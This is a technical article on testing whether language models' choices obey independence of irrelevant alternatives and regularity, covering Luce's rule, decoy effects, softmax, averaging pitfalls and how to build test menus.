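# Measuring independence-of-irrelevant-alternatives violations in language models

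## What the rule requires of a chooser that answers by chance

In the theory of choice, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the idea that a preference between two options should not depend on what else is available. Kenneth Arrow's condition on voting rules has the same name but concerns the combined votes of many people. The condition here concerns a single chooser facing different menus, where a menu is the set of options on offer at one time. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated a version for choosers whose answers vary from one occasion to the next. It requires the odds of picking one option over another to be the same in every menu that contains both.

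Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, answer by chance in this sense, since they can give different answers to the same question. They also increasingly make choices that matter, and Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, mention negotiation, lending and advice on household savings. A firm that asks a model to pick between two suppliers has reason to care whether adding a third, plainly worse bid can change its choice.

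### From fixed answers to probabilities

If a chooser always gives the same answer to the same menu, the rule requires that when it picks A from A, B and C, it also picks A from A and B. Economists call this property α. Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, state it for choosers who may find several options acceptable. An option that is acceptable in a large menu must stay acceptable in any smaller menu that still contains it.

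When a chooser's answers vary, testing them against property α can both flag violations that are due to chance and miss real changes. Suppose a chooser picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time from the pair, and picks A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 from all three. The odds of A to B are 3 to 2 in both menus, so adding C doesn't affect them. If we ask once with each menu, the chooser takes A from the three and B from the two with probability 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/5, and does the reverse with probability 1/3 × 3/5 = 1/5. Four trials in ten therefore contradict property α by chance. Comparing only the most frequent answers avoids these false alarms but misses real changes. For example, if adding C cuts the odds of A to B from 9 to 1 down to 6 to 4, A is still the most frequent answer in both menus.

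The rule therefore has to apply to the probabilities themselves. Luce's form gives each option i a positive number v_i, which Becker and DeGroot (1974), in *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects*, call its "strict utility". The probability of choosing i from a menu S is its share of the total:

P(i in S) = v_i / (sum of v_j over all j in S)

In the example, the values are 3, 2 and 1. The form assumes that no option beats another with certainty. Dividing the probability of a by the probability of b cancels the total and leaves v_a / v_b, which doesn't depend on the other options on the menu.

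Luce also proved the converse, that a chooser with constant odds must have this form. For a finite set of options, let v_i be the probability of choosing i from the full set. Under IIA, the ratios between these values stay the same in every smaller menu. Since the probabilities in each menu must add up to one, the probability of choosing i must be v_i divided by the sum of the values in that menu. The values are unique up to a common factor, so 3, 2 and 1 describe the same chooser as 30, 20 and 10.

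A test compares two options, called the focal pair, in a smaller menu and in a larger one that also contains an added option. The natural measure of change is the log-odds shift, which is the natural logarithm of the pair's probability ratio in the larger menu minus the same logarithm in the smaller one, measured in nats. IIA holds for the pair exactly when the shift is zero.

### Regularity, a weaker rule

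Regularity requires that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. If T contains every option in S, then P(a in T) ≤ P(a in S) for every a in S. Many economists treat regularity as the probabilistic counterpart of property α. Caliari and Petri collect several statements of that view and argue that regularity is a stronger requirement than property α. Some authors also use the name IIA for property α, but from here on IIA means Luce's constant odds.

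Luce's form implies regularity. Write V_S for the total value of the options in S, and V_T for the total in T. Then

P(a in T) = v_a / V_T = (v_a / V_S) × (V_S / V_T) = P(a in S) × P(S in T)

where P(S in T) is the probability that a choice from T falls on some member of S. That factor cannot exceed one, so P(a in T) cannot exceed P(a in S). In the running example, A's probability in the larger menu is 3/5 × 5/6 = 1/2. Any breach of regularity is therefore also a breach of IIA.

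*A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* nevertheless says that IIA does not logically imply regularity. The proof above is sound, but it depends on the exact wording of IIA and on one further premise. Some authors use the name IIA for a looser condition, that an added option may not reverse the order of the existing ones. If adding a third option changes a chooser's probabilities from 60% and 40% to 70%, 20% and 10%, the chooser satisfies that condition but breaks regularity, because the first option's probability rises.

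The further premise is that the chooser always picks something from the menu. Echenique, Saito and Tserenjigmid (2014) point out in *The Perception-Adjusted Luce Model* that Luce's model can break regularity once the chooser may decline to choose. Suppose a and b are each chosen 20% of the time and the chooser declines the other 60%. After option c is added, a and b rise to 40% each, c gets 10%, and the chooser declines only 10% of the time. The odds of a to b stay even, but both probabilities double, which breaks regularity. Language models sometimes refuse or reply with something that is not on the menu, so this exception matters in practice.

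Caliari and Petri analyse another case, a two-stage version of the model in which the chooser first discards part of the menu and then applies Luce's form to the rest. Let x have value 1 and y value 9, so that x gets 10% of choices from the pair. Suppose that adding z, also with value 1, makes the chooser drop y at the first stage. The share of x then rises to 50%, which violates regularity even though the final step obeys Luce's form in both menus.

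### Random utility

Random utility models, a large family that economists use for variable choice, fall between IIA and regularity in strictness. In these models, the chooser draws a utility for every option from a joint probability distribution that does not depend on the menu, then picks the available option with the highest utility. The draw can represent passing moods or differences between members of a population.

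All models that draw a ranking of the options at random and choose the highest-ranked one available satisfy regularity, which means that adding options to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Any draw that ranks option a first in the larger menu also ranks it first in the smaller one.

Luce's form is the special case in which each utility is a fixed part, ln v_i, plus a random part drawn independently for each option from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with dinner recipes. Each recipe has a base appeal, and each diner's taste adds a random amount to it. If a diner who happens to like one curry also tends to like the next, the random parts are no longer independent, and the odds between two recipes no longer stay constant when other recipes are added or removed.

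### The red bus and the blue bus

Gérard Debreu made the classic objection to IIA in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example, which Echenique and colleagues retell, used two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and a suite by Debussy. Later writers replaced the recordings with a commuter's transport options.

A commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time, so v_car = v_red = 1. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its paint. The commuter would be indifferent between the two buses, so v_blue = 1 as well. Luce's form now gives each option 1/3, so the car's share drops from 1/2 to 1/3. With ten colours of bus it would be 1/11. A sensible commuter would keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses, 1/4 each. The odds of car to red bus would then rise from 1 to 2, a log-odds shift of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

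Changing the values does not make the form fit both menus. With each bus set to 1/2, the form gives the right answer for the three-way menu but predicts that the commuter drives two days in three when only the red bus runs.

The sensible commuter violates IIA but satisfies regularity, since the car stays at 1/2 and the red bus falls from 1/2 to 1/4. So regularity does not imply IIA. A random utility model can produce this pattern if the commuter prefers to drive on half of all mornings and picks between the buses at random on the other half. Violating IIA also need not be a mistake. When the added option is a clone, meaning that it repeats or paraphrases one already on the menu, we should expect the odds between the cloned option and the others to change.

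Xu and colleagues found the same problem in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the best of several model answers, and developers fit a reward model to those picks, usually in Luce's form. The experiment used short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller answers from GPT-4, which a large majority of annotators preferred. The reward model ranked the fuller answers higher when it was trained on pairs, but ranked the short answers higher when it was trained on sets of four with one short answer and three full ones. The arithmetic is the same as in the bus example. If 70% of annotators want a full answer and divide evenly among the three, each full answer gets about 23% of the picks, while the short one gets 30%.

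### Three ways in which people break the rules

*Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) surveys experiments on people, which have shown three recurring effects of adding an option.

- **Similarity effect:** an added option that closely resembles one member of the focal pair takes choices mainly from that member, and so lowers its odds against the other. This breaks IIA and is compatible with regularity.
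- **Compromise effect:** an added option at one extreme turns a member of the pair into the middle choice and raises its odds. This breaks IIA, and it breaks regularity too if the middle option's own share goes up.
- **Attraction effect:** an added option that is clearly worse than one member of the pair, but not clearly worse than the other, raises the share of the member it resembles. This breaks regularity and therefore IIA.

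A decoy is an option added to a pair to shift the choice between them. The target is the original option the decoy is meant to help, and the competitor is the other original option.

The table shows the bus example alongside two experiments by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, using Echenique and colleagues' figures. The added option was a top-of-the-line model in the camera experiment and a more expensive Panasonic in the microwave experiment.

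| Focal pair | Odds, smaller menu | Odds, larger menu | Log-odds shift (nats) | Share of the first-named option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car against red bus (hypothetical) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 50% to 50% |
| Mid-range against basic camera | 1.00 | 2.59 | 0.95 | 50% to 57% |
| Panasonic against Emerson microwave | 0.75 | 2.22 | 1.08 | 43% to 60% |

The evidence against regularity is weaker for the cameras than for the microwaves. *Deviations of rational choice* reports the camera results in round fractions. The mid-range model's share is about one half in both menus, and the other models have about a quarter each in the larger one. Rounded this way, the results show no violation of regularity, but the odds of choosing the mid-range model over the other model in the smaller menu still double when the third is added.

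Emerson was the most common choice from the pair of microwaves, but Panasonic was the most common choice from the trio. This reversal rules out Luce's form and a wider class of models too. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* describes this class as "simple scalable" models, in which each option has one fixed value, and its probability of being chosen rises with that value and falls with the values of its rivals. No model in the class allows two options to switch order when a third is added.

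*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025) reports that Luce once called regularity the only such axiom the data had not yet contradicted. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto then contradicted it by demonstrating the attraction effect. The paper also cites studies that found a weak or reversed effect, and a careful study with films as the options that found none.

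### Scores, softmax and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(s_i / τ) / (sum of exp(s_j / τ) over the whole vocabulary)

Here s_i is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, a positive number that the user or the provider sets. Low temperatures concentrate the probability on the highest-scoring token, and high temperatures spread it more evenly across the tokens. A random draw then selects the next token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text.

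To turn this into a choice experiment, a researcher lists the options under labels such as A and B and asks for the label alone. The probability of the token "A" is then the probability of choosing whatever stands under A. (If the model first writes out some reasoning, the final scores depend on that text too, and the choice probability is an average over everything it might have written.)

Softmax is Luce's form with v_i = exp(s_i / τ). Buchanan and Foster describe the equivalent random utility model, in which the scores s_i are the fixed part of utility and Gumbel noise multiplied by τ is the random part. An economist studying people has to infer the fixed part from many choices, but a researcher can read it directly from an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public.

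Within one prompt, language models satisfy IIA by construction, but only in a limited sense. The odds of label A to label B are exp((s_A − s_B) / τ), which doesn't depend on any other label's score. If A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1, the odds of A to B are e, about 2.72. If the model is then forbidden to answer C and the other probabilities are rescaled, the odds are still 2.72. This doesn't show that the model would satisfy IIA if C were removed from the prompt, because the prompt contains all three options in both cases and only the set of permitted answers has changed.

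A real test removes C from the prompt, so the model recomputes every score from a different text. Suppose A and B score 2 and 1 when they are the only options, and A, B and C score 1.4, 1.6 and −1 when C is added. Ignoring all other tokens, B's probability is 27% in the first prompt and 53% in the second. Softmax holds exactly in each prompt, but adding C nearly doubles B's probability, which violates both regularity and IIA. The log-odds of B against A shift by 1.2 nats. The random utility model fits each prompt separately, but its fixed part changes between them, and regularity is guaranteed only when utilities do not depend on the menu.

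At a given temperature, IIA requires the score gap between the two focal options to be the same in both prompts. Softmax does not ensure this, so it has to be tested. Buchanan and Foster define IIA for language models this way, but they require the added option to be worse than both members of the pair. In their investment questions, the added option has a lower expected return and a higher risk than either. This restriction excludes clones, for which a shift would be reasonable. It also makes the test narrower than Luce's rule, which covers every menu containing the pair.

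The definition also assumes that one unit of preference corresponds to the same number of score units in every prompt. If a longer menu shrank every score by a fifth, a gap of 1 between two options would become 0.8, and the odds would fall from 2.72 to 2.23. This would break Luce's rule even though the model's underlying ranking and the relative sizes of its preferences had not changed.

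## Deciding what would count as a violation

A language model's answer distribution depends on the exact text of the prompt, and many different prompts can offer the same menu. The same model can therefore pass an IIA test with one set of prompts and fail it with another. Before running a test, the researcher has to decide what IIA should apply to. The main candidates are the answers to one exact prompt, the average over many prompts, the most frequent answer, and the whole process of a model that reasons before answering.

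### What each kind of test can support

The narrowest test uses one exact prompt, with and without the added option. This suits a firm that sends the same template thousands of times a day and changes only the bids, because any quirks of the template affect every decision. The result may not apply to a template with different wording. Buchanan and Foster also restrict the model to single-token answers, which they liken to people's fast, associative judgements, so their IIA results may not hold for a model that reasons first.

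A broader test averages the answer probabilities over several option orders and wordings. It supports claims about a population of users who phrase the same request differently, such as the share who would end up with supplier A. It doesn't describe what happens to any one user. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that each user receives only one sampled response.

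Testing the most frequent answer makes sense when software acts on the top answer and ignores the probabilities, but the results can be very different from those of a test of the odds. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. Adding one label shifted the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival by more than noise could explain, for every type of added label they tested. But on messages from bank customers, the top answer changed in only 5 to 6% of cases for most types, and in 15% when the added label paraphrased the rival. Some of those changes are presumably noise, since identical calls to Jev often return different probabilities.

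Buchanan and Foster found much the same in their investment questions, where the order of a model's preferences stayed fairly stable but their strength did not. Such shifts may not matter to a user who only needs the top answer, but they matter to a company that forwards a message to a human whenever the top probability is below 80%.

The fourth possibility is to let the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and to test the whole process. This is the right test for an AI agent that works this way in practice, but the menu can change the reasoning as well as the final answer.

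### Averaging can change the odds

Suppose a researcher uses two wordings equally often. One might list the options' prices first and the other their warranties. The model's choices follow Luce's form under each wording, but the options' strengths differ. A, B and C have strengths 9, 1 and 10 under wording 1, and 1, 9 and almost 0 under wording 2.

| | A and B, smaller menu | A, B and C, larger menu | Log-odds of A to B, smaller menu | Log-odds of A to B, larger menu |
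|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.05, 0.50 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Wording 2 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.90, 0.00 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.275, 0.475, 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.55 |
| Average of the log-odds | | | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adding C leaves the odds of A against B unchanged under each wording, yet the log-odds computed from the averaged probabilities shift by −0.55 nats. This happens because the model chooses C half the time under wording 1, which favours A, and almost never under wording 2, which favours B. Two thirds of the remaining A and B answers therefore come from wording 2.

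Averaging can even reverse the order of A and B. If the researcher uses wording 1 for 55% of the prompts, A leads B by 54% to 46% in the smaller menu, but B leads A by about 43% to 29% in the larger one. In both menus, A beats B under wording 1 and loses to B under wording 2.

Psychologists have run into the same problem with groups of people. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* cites work by Wesley Hutchinson, Wagner Kamakura and John Lynch, who showed that a mixed group can show a context effect that none of its subgroups shows.

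Whether to average probabilities or log-odds depends on the claim. If users split evenly between the two wordings, the shift of −0.55 nats correctly describes how their combined choices change. But it does not show that adding C changes how the model compares A with B within any one prompt. To measure that, the researcher should compute the log-odds shift for each wording and then average the shifts.

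Averaging log-odds can also hide violations when shifts in opposite directions cancel. Shifts of +0.5 nats in one wording and −0.5 in another average to zero, though both wordings violate IIA. Rajput and colleagues found this kind of cancellation across messages. When they added a label similar to the correct one, the typical size of the shift, regardless of direction, was 0.26 to 0.31 nats after removing noise. The signed average was 0.008 nats, which they could not distinguish from zero. A test of IIA therefore needs to measure the size of the shifts as well as their signed average.

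Log-odds also give a lot of weight to prompts where the choice is nearly certain. Moving from 99% against 1% to 99.9% against 0.1% shifts the log-odds by 2.3 nats, although fewer than one answer in a hundred changes. Moving from 50% against 50% to 60% against 40% shifts them by only 0.4 nats.

Fixing the prompt may not remove every mixture. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items, such as two jokes or two people in a moral dilemma about a runaway car. The models' choices often formed cycles. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking with independent random noise added to each item could explain the patterns, even among comparisons with the same prompt and option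 order.

A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. If the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally common, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. The researchers offer the mixture only as a description of the models' behaviour, not as its mechanism. They also tested only pairs, so their results don't show whether the models satisfy IIA. But if a model behaves like a mixture, its odds could shift under a fixed prompt for the same reason as in the table.

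### Averaging cannot create a regularity violation

Regularity survives averaging as long as each wording has the same weight in both menus. Let P_w(a in S) be the probability of choosing a from menu S under wording w, and let q_w be the weight of that wording, with all the weights adding up to one. The averaged probability is

P(a in S) = sum over w of q_w × P_w(a in S)

Let T be a larger menu that contains every option in S. If regularity holds in every wording, then P_w(a in T) ≤ P_w(a in S) for each w. Multiplying both sides by q_w, which is never negative, and summing over the wordings gives P(a in T) ≤ P(a in S). So if adding an option raises another option's averaged probability, it must raise that option's probability in at least one wording. In the table, A falls from 0.50 to 0.275 and B from 0.50 to 0.475, as they must.

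In averaged data, a regularity violation is stronger evidence than a shift in the odds. Finding no violation is weaker evidence, because averaging can hide one. If adding an option raises A's share from 40% to 50% in one wording and lowers it from 40% to 20% in another, the average falls from 40% to 35%, which hides the violation in the first wording.

Restrictions other than regularity also survive averaging. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) models shoppers who see the same products every time while the seller changes which ones carry a label such as "best-seller". In the model, a label can only make a product more attractive. Suppose 70% of shoppers choose product a when nothing has a label, 45% when only b or only c has one, and 10% when both do. No fixed population of such shoppers could produce these figures, even though a reasonably loses customers as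 its rivals gain labels. Labeling b alone draws 25% of shoppers away from a, and so does labeling c alone, so labeling both can draw away at most 50%, which would leave a with at least 20%.

### When the weights differ between menus

The proof fails if the researcher balances the option orders in one menu but not in the other. Suppose a model picks whichever of A and B comes first 75% of the time and never chooses C. The researcher always lists the smaller menu as B, A, but shows the larger menu in all six orders. A gets 25% of the answers in the smaller menu. In the larger one, it comes before B in half of the orders, so it gets 50%. This looks like a large regularity violation and a shift of 1.1 nats, but adding C has no effect in any order.

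To avoid this, the researcher can take the six orders of the larger menu and delete C from each. Three become A, B and three become B, A, so the smaller menu should use both orders equally. For every comparison, Rajput and colleagues averaged the log-odds over both orders of the focal pair and used the same number of calls for each menu. This cancelled any lean towards the first option.

Unequal weights can also enter during the analysis. *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* gives an example with two cars, A and B, shown with a third car that is meant to help A in the first menu and B in the second. A participant chooses A 30 times and B 20 times from the first menu, and A 15 times and B 10 times from the second, so the odds are 3 to 2 both times. Across both menus, the car that the third was meant to help (the target) is chosen 40 times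 out of 75, or 53%, which suggests a small effect. Calculating the target's share separately for each menu gives 60% and 40%, which average 50%.

The mistake arose because the participant chose the third car less often from the first menu, which gave that menu more weight in the pooled data. Several published studies had pooled their data this way. When the researchers reanalysed five experiments with better measures, at least a quarter of the results changed qualitatively. The same problem can arise with language models if a researcher discards refusals and pools the remaining answers, because prompts that draw more refusals then count for less.

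Reasoning models raise a problem that the researcher can't fix by balancing the prompts. Write r for a possible piece of reasoning. The probability of answer a from menu S is

P(a in S) = sum over r of P(r given S) × P(a given r and S)

The weights P(r given S) depend on the menu, so the proof doesn't apply. Suppose a model reasons about either price or quality. It picks A 90% of the time after reasoning about price and 10% of the time after reasoning about quality. With only A and B on offer, it reasons about price half the time and quality half the time, so it picks A 50% of the time. Now add a very cheap option C that the model never chooses, but that makes it reason about price 80% of the time. The probability of A rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, even though each kind of reasoning leads to A as often as before.

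This is a real violation of regularity by the whole process. The researcher controls how often each wording appears, but the model produces its reasoning in response to the menu, so the change in reasoning is part of its reaction to C. Pasting the same reasoning into both prompts would remove the effect but test only the final step.

Economists have a similar model, called rational inattention, of people for whom paying attention takes effort. The chooser decides what is worth finding out before choosing. A new option may be good only in certain circumstances, which makes it worth checking whether those circumstances hold, and the chooser may then learn that one of the old options is better. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) gives an example in which adding a fourth option raises the probability of choosing the first, which violates regularity.

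### When the menu carries information

A change in the odds may also be a sensible response to something the chooser learned from the menu. Luce and Howard Raiffa described such a case in 1957. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon when the choice is salmon or steak. After learning that the restaurant also serves frog legs, the diner switches to steak. The usual explanation is that a kitchen that prepares frog legs probably knows how to cook a steak. *Contextuality and the Weak Axiom in the Theory of Choice* (2015) uses a version of this example.

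Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the chooser's goals or values. In one example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than going home, but goes home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine, because the offer reveals something about the host. In another, a polite guest leaves the last apple in a fruit bowl but takes one when there are two. The second apple gives the guest no new information, but it lets them take an apple without taking the last one.

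Shoppers can learn from a menu in the same way. *Contextual Inference in Markets* (Kamenica, 2008) showed how the compromise effect can arise when consumers are rational and firms are better informed. Buyers who know their tastes are average, but don't know what counts as an average product, can reasonably choose the middle of the range. Adding a more expensive model changes which product is in the middle.

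*Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 experiment by Drazen Prelec and colleagues that measured how much of the attraction and compromise effects this kind of inference explains. Participants first compared their own tastes with those of other consumers. They then saw two or three products and estimated how good each one was relative to the whole market. The researchers used these answers to predict how a third product should affect rational buyers, and compared the predictions with choices made a week later. The effects were somewhat larger than predicted, but inference accounted for most of them.

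The options listed in a language model's prompt could convey information about the user's preferences. A user who lists three laptops costing $600, $900 and $2,500 has revealed more about their budget than one who lists only the first two. If adding the third laptop makes the model more likely to choose the $900 laptop over the $600 one, the model may have made a reasonable guess about what the user wants.

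An added option can even help with a calculation. The forum post *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* compares a £10 bet that 1 + 1 = 2 with a £30 bet that the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1. The author puts the chance of winning the second bet at slightly less than one in four and chooses the first. The post then adds a £20 bet that 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173. This factorisation is correct, and anyone who finds it plausible should switch to the £30 bet.

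One answer to the objection is to add options that carry no useful information. Rajput and colleagues added a news topic to a choice between two banking labels for a customer's request. The news topic seems unlikely to reveal anything about which label fits, and it received at most 0.1% of the probability. Even so, the odds between the two banking labels typically shifted by 0.20 to 0.23 nats, beyond the noise.

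Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4% when the list was expanded to 255 options with unrelated labels. Sound inference should not usually make answers less accurate, so something else must cause at least some of the effect of longer lists.

It is harder to rule out that an added option carries information when the options involve numbers that the model may not evaluate exactly. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) considers choices between gambles, such as an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15. The added gamble is a 78% chance of $10, which has a lower probability and a smaller payoff than the first. It would tell a perfect calculator of expected values nothing new, but for someone who can only estimate them, the fact that the first gamble clearly beats another is weak evidence that it is good. The paper shows that a chooser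 who combines such comparisons with rough estimates earns more on average than one who uses the estimates alone, and also shows the attraction effect. A model that answers without calculating the expected values might be in a similar position.

A second answer is to give the model the same information with both menus. One reply to the forum post suggests showing all three bets first and then offering either two or three of them. In a product test, both prompts could state the range of market prices, or both could list C, with one marking it as sold out. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) also formally distinguishes the menu from a "choice context" of options that the chooser can see but not select. In the paper's model, an unavailable option can still distort the choice by showing that an available option is better than it. Listing C in both prompts keeps this influence the same.

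The drawback is that the test then measures only the effect of making C available. In ordinary use, adding an option also shows it to the model for the first time. A company that wants to know whether a supplier can sway its AI agent by submitting an extra bid should include the effect of seeing the bid.

Researchers can also measure the inference directly. McKenzie and colleagues describe experiments in which one group sees a menu and estimates what is typical for the market. A second group receives estimates from one menu or another, and everyone in it evaluates the same option. If the second group's evaluations differ in the same way as those of people who saw the original menus, the information is enough to explain the effect. With a language model, separate calls could replace the two groups.

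A shift in the odds caused by a sensible inference still violates Luce's rule, and it still affects anyone who treats a model's probabilities as fixed properties of the options. The objection challenges the further claim that the model has made a mistake. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that this claim requires assuming both that the added option conveys no relevant information and that the chooser has a complete ranking of the options.

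The second assumption can fail when values are imprecise. Suppose a chooser thinks one point of quality is worth somewhere between two and three points of convenience. Giving up one point of quality for one of convenience is clearly a bad trade, but giving it up for two and a half is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. If an added option changes whether the chooser accepts the second trade, neither choice is necessarily wrong.

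### Stating the claim in advance

A testable claim has to specify the object, the rule, the population of prompts and the smallest shift that matters. Specifying the population means stating which kinds of options, wordings and orders it includes and how much weight each gets. Rajput and colleagues, for example, measured shifts only on messages for which both focal labels had received at least 5% of the probability in an earlier run. This left 647 of 2,500 messages, so the measured shifts describe contested cases. The shift also depended on the position of the added label. A paraphrase of the strongest wrong label shifted the odds towards the correct one by 0.57 nats when it came first and 0.36 nats when it came last.

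The smallest shift that matters depends on the use. A shift of 0.2 nats raises an option's probability from 50% to 55%, but from 95% only to about 96%. Without a minimum size, researchers running a large enough experiment will detect differences too small to affect anyone, while those running a small one may find nothing and give the impression that the model satisfies IIA. Rajput and colleagues set their decision rules before collecting the data. For the paraphrase test, they would have accepted that the odds were constant only if the 90% confidence interval for the average shift lay within 0.10 nats of zero. For their main test, they set no minimum size and tested only whether the shifts were larger than noise would produce.

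For the firm choosing between suppliers, a complete claim might read: "When the model answers with a single token at temperature 1, adding a bid worse than both existing bids shifts the log-odds between them by more than 0.2 nats in either direction, averaged over our twelve templates and all bid orders with equal weight." The data support the claim if the confidence interval for the average shift lies entirely above 0.2 or entirely below −0.2, and count against it if the interval lies entirely between those values. If the interval crosses either value, the firm needs more data.

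## Building the menus

The firm with two supplier bids now has to choose which bids to test and what to add to them. The focal bids are X and Y, and the added bid is Z. The letters A, B and C are reserved for the answer labels in the prompt. X scores 80 for quality and 50 for delivery speed, while Y scores 50 and 80.

### Choosing the focal pair

A test works best when the model is close to indifferent between X and Y, because a given log-odds shift then changes the most answers. If the model favoured X by 99 to 1, a shift of 0.5 nats towards X would cut the number of Y answers in 1,000 from about ten to about six, a difference too small for most experiments to detect reliably.

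The standard error of log-odds estimated from n independent answers is roughly 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)), where p is X's share. With 100 answers, the error is 0.2 nats at an even split and about 1 nat at 99 to 1, so the 99-to-1 pair needs about 25 times as many answers as the even one for the same precision. Buchanan and Foster derive the same weight, p(1 − p), and recommend first testing a broad range of pairs to find where the model picks each option about equally often, then repeating questions near that point.

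Selecting near-even pairs and measuring the model's choices on the smaller menu require separate sets of answers. Suppose a model picks X over Y 70% of the time in each of 1,000 pairs, and adding Z doesn't change the ratio of X to Y. The researcher asks about each pair ten times and keeps those that split five to five. About 100 pairs do so by chance. When the researcher adds Z to these pairs and asks again, X gets about 70% of the answers that are X or Y. If the original five-to-five answers are used as the smaller-menu measurement, the log-odds appear to shift by about ln(70/30), or 0.85 nats, even though Z had no effect on them.

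This is regression to the mean, in which results picked for being unusual tend to be more ordinary the next time. Asking about the selected pairs again without Z would also give 70%, so the false shift would disappear. Averaging over many pairs can't reliably replace this step, because false shifts in opposite directions cancel in the signed average but still inflate the typical size of the shifts.

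Rajput and colleagues chose each message's two focal labels from a separate run that listed every label in two random orders. They did not use that run's results as measurements.

A separate run can still miss the point of indifference. In *Attraction to similar options*, a calibration task adjusted two lotteries until each person should have been indifferent between them. People still chose the safer lottery more often in the main task, though the difference was significant in only one of the two experiments on people. The smaller menu therefore belongs in the main run, even if the model seemed indifferent between the two options in an earlier run.

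Choosing pairs because they once produced a large effect causes a similar error. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reused two products from an earlier experiment on people, in which the target had received 80% and 82% of the choices between target and competitor. They also tested three products with new attribute values. The attraction effect was significant in 20 of 24 combinations of format and order for the old products, and in 11 of 24 for the new ones. Selection may explain some of that gap, but the old products were also cheaper, and their attributes used less similar scales.

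Well-known examples carry an extra risk with language models because they may appear in the training data. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern about earlier tests of models that imitate particular people, and includes newly designed studies among its own tests. Inventing new products and numbers is an easy precaution.

### Choosing the added option

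The kind of option added determines what a shift can reveal.

| Added bid Z | Example (quality, speed) | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than X only | 70, 40 | Whether a poor neighbour helps or hurts X |
| Worse than both | 40, 40 | Whether a bid with no merit changes the odds |
| Similar to X, but not worse | 75, 55 | Whether Z takes choices mainly from X |
| Unrelated | An offer to clean the offices | Whether any extra entry changes the odds |
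| Clone | X's bid in other words | Whether the model treats the two as one bid |
| Phantom | Any of these, marked "withdrawn" | Whether seeing Z is enough |

A sensible buyer has no reason to choose a bid worse than both X and Y, so the effect of adding one is easy to interpret. The bid should also be equally far from both. A bid scoring 49 and 20 is also worse than both, but it nearly matches Y on quality and may draw attention to that comparison.

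An option similar to X can have two opposing effects. A bid scoring 90 and 40 resembles X, which should reduce X's share of choices. But it also makes X the middle option, which could raise that share through the compromise effect. Placing Z between X and Y, at 75 and 55, avoids making X the middle option.

When the task has a correct answer, a similar option may be correct too. Rajput and colleagues had another language model check 300 of their similar labels without knowing the results. They dropped the four it flagged as plausible correct answers, and estimate that about 15 more remained among the contested messages. Adding a label similar to the strongest wrong one shifted the odds towards the correct label by 0.10 nats on average, which is the direction of the similarity effect.

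An unrelated option should have no plausible link to the question. Rajput and colleagues left business news out of the news topics they added because it could fit a message about banking. A clone should be closer in meaning to its original than to the other focal option. They excluded 69 of 2,500 messages from their main clone analysis because the paraphrase of the wrong label failed this test. When a clone passes, Luce's rule and common sense predict different odds, as with the red and blue buses.

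A researcher can use a phantom, an unavailable option such as a sold-out product or a withdrawn bid, to test the effect of an option better than X. If that option were available, it would win. Studies of people disagree about the effect. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Scott Highhouse in which an unavailable option helped a similar but worse option about as much as an available option helped a similar but better one. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* describes a repulsion effect, in which a similar but better option makes people less likely to choose the target. A test with phantoms should therefore allow for a shift in either direction.

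### Adding text without adding an option

Adding an option also makes the prompt longer, and the extra text alone could change the answer. A control prompt keeps the two bids but replaces the added option with a passage of about the same length that is unrelated to either bid, such as a note on where the firm stores its tender documents.

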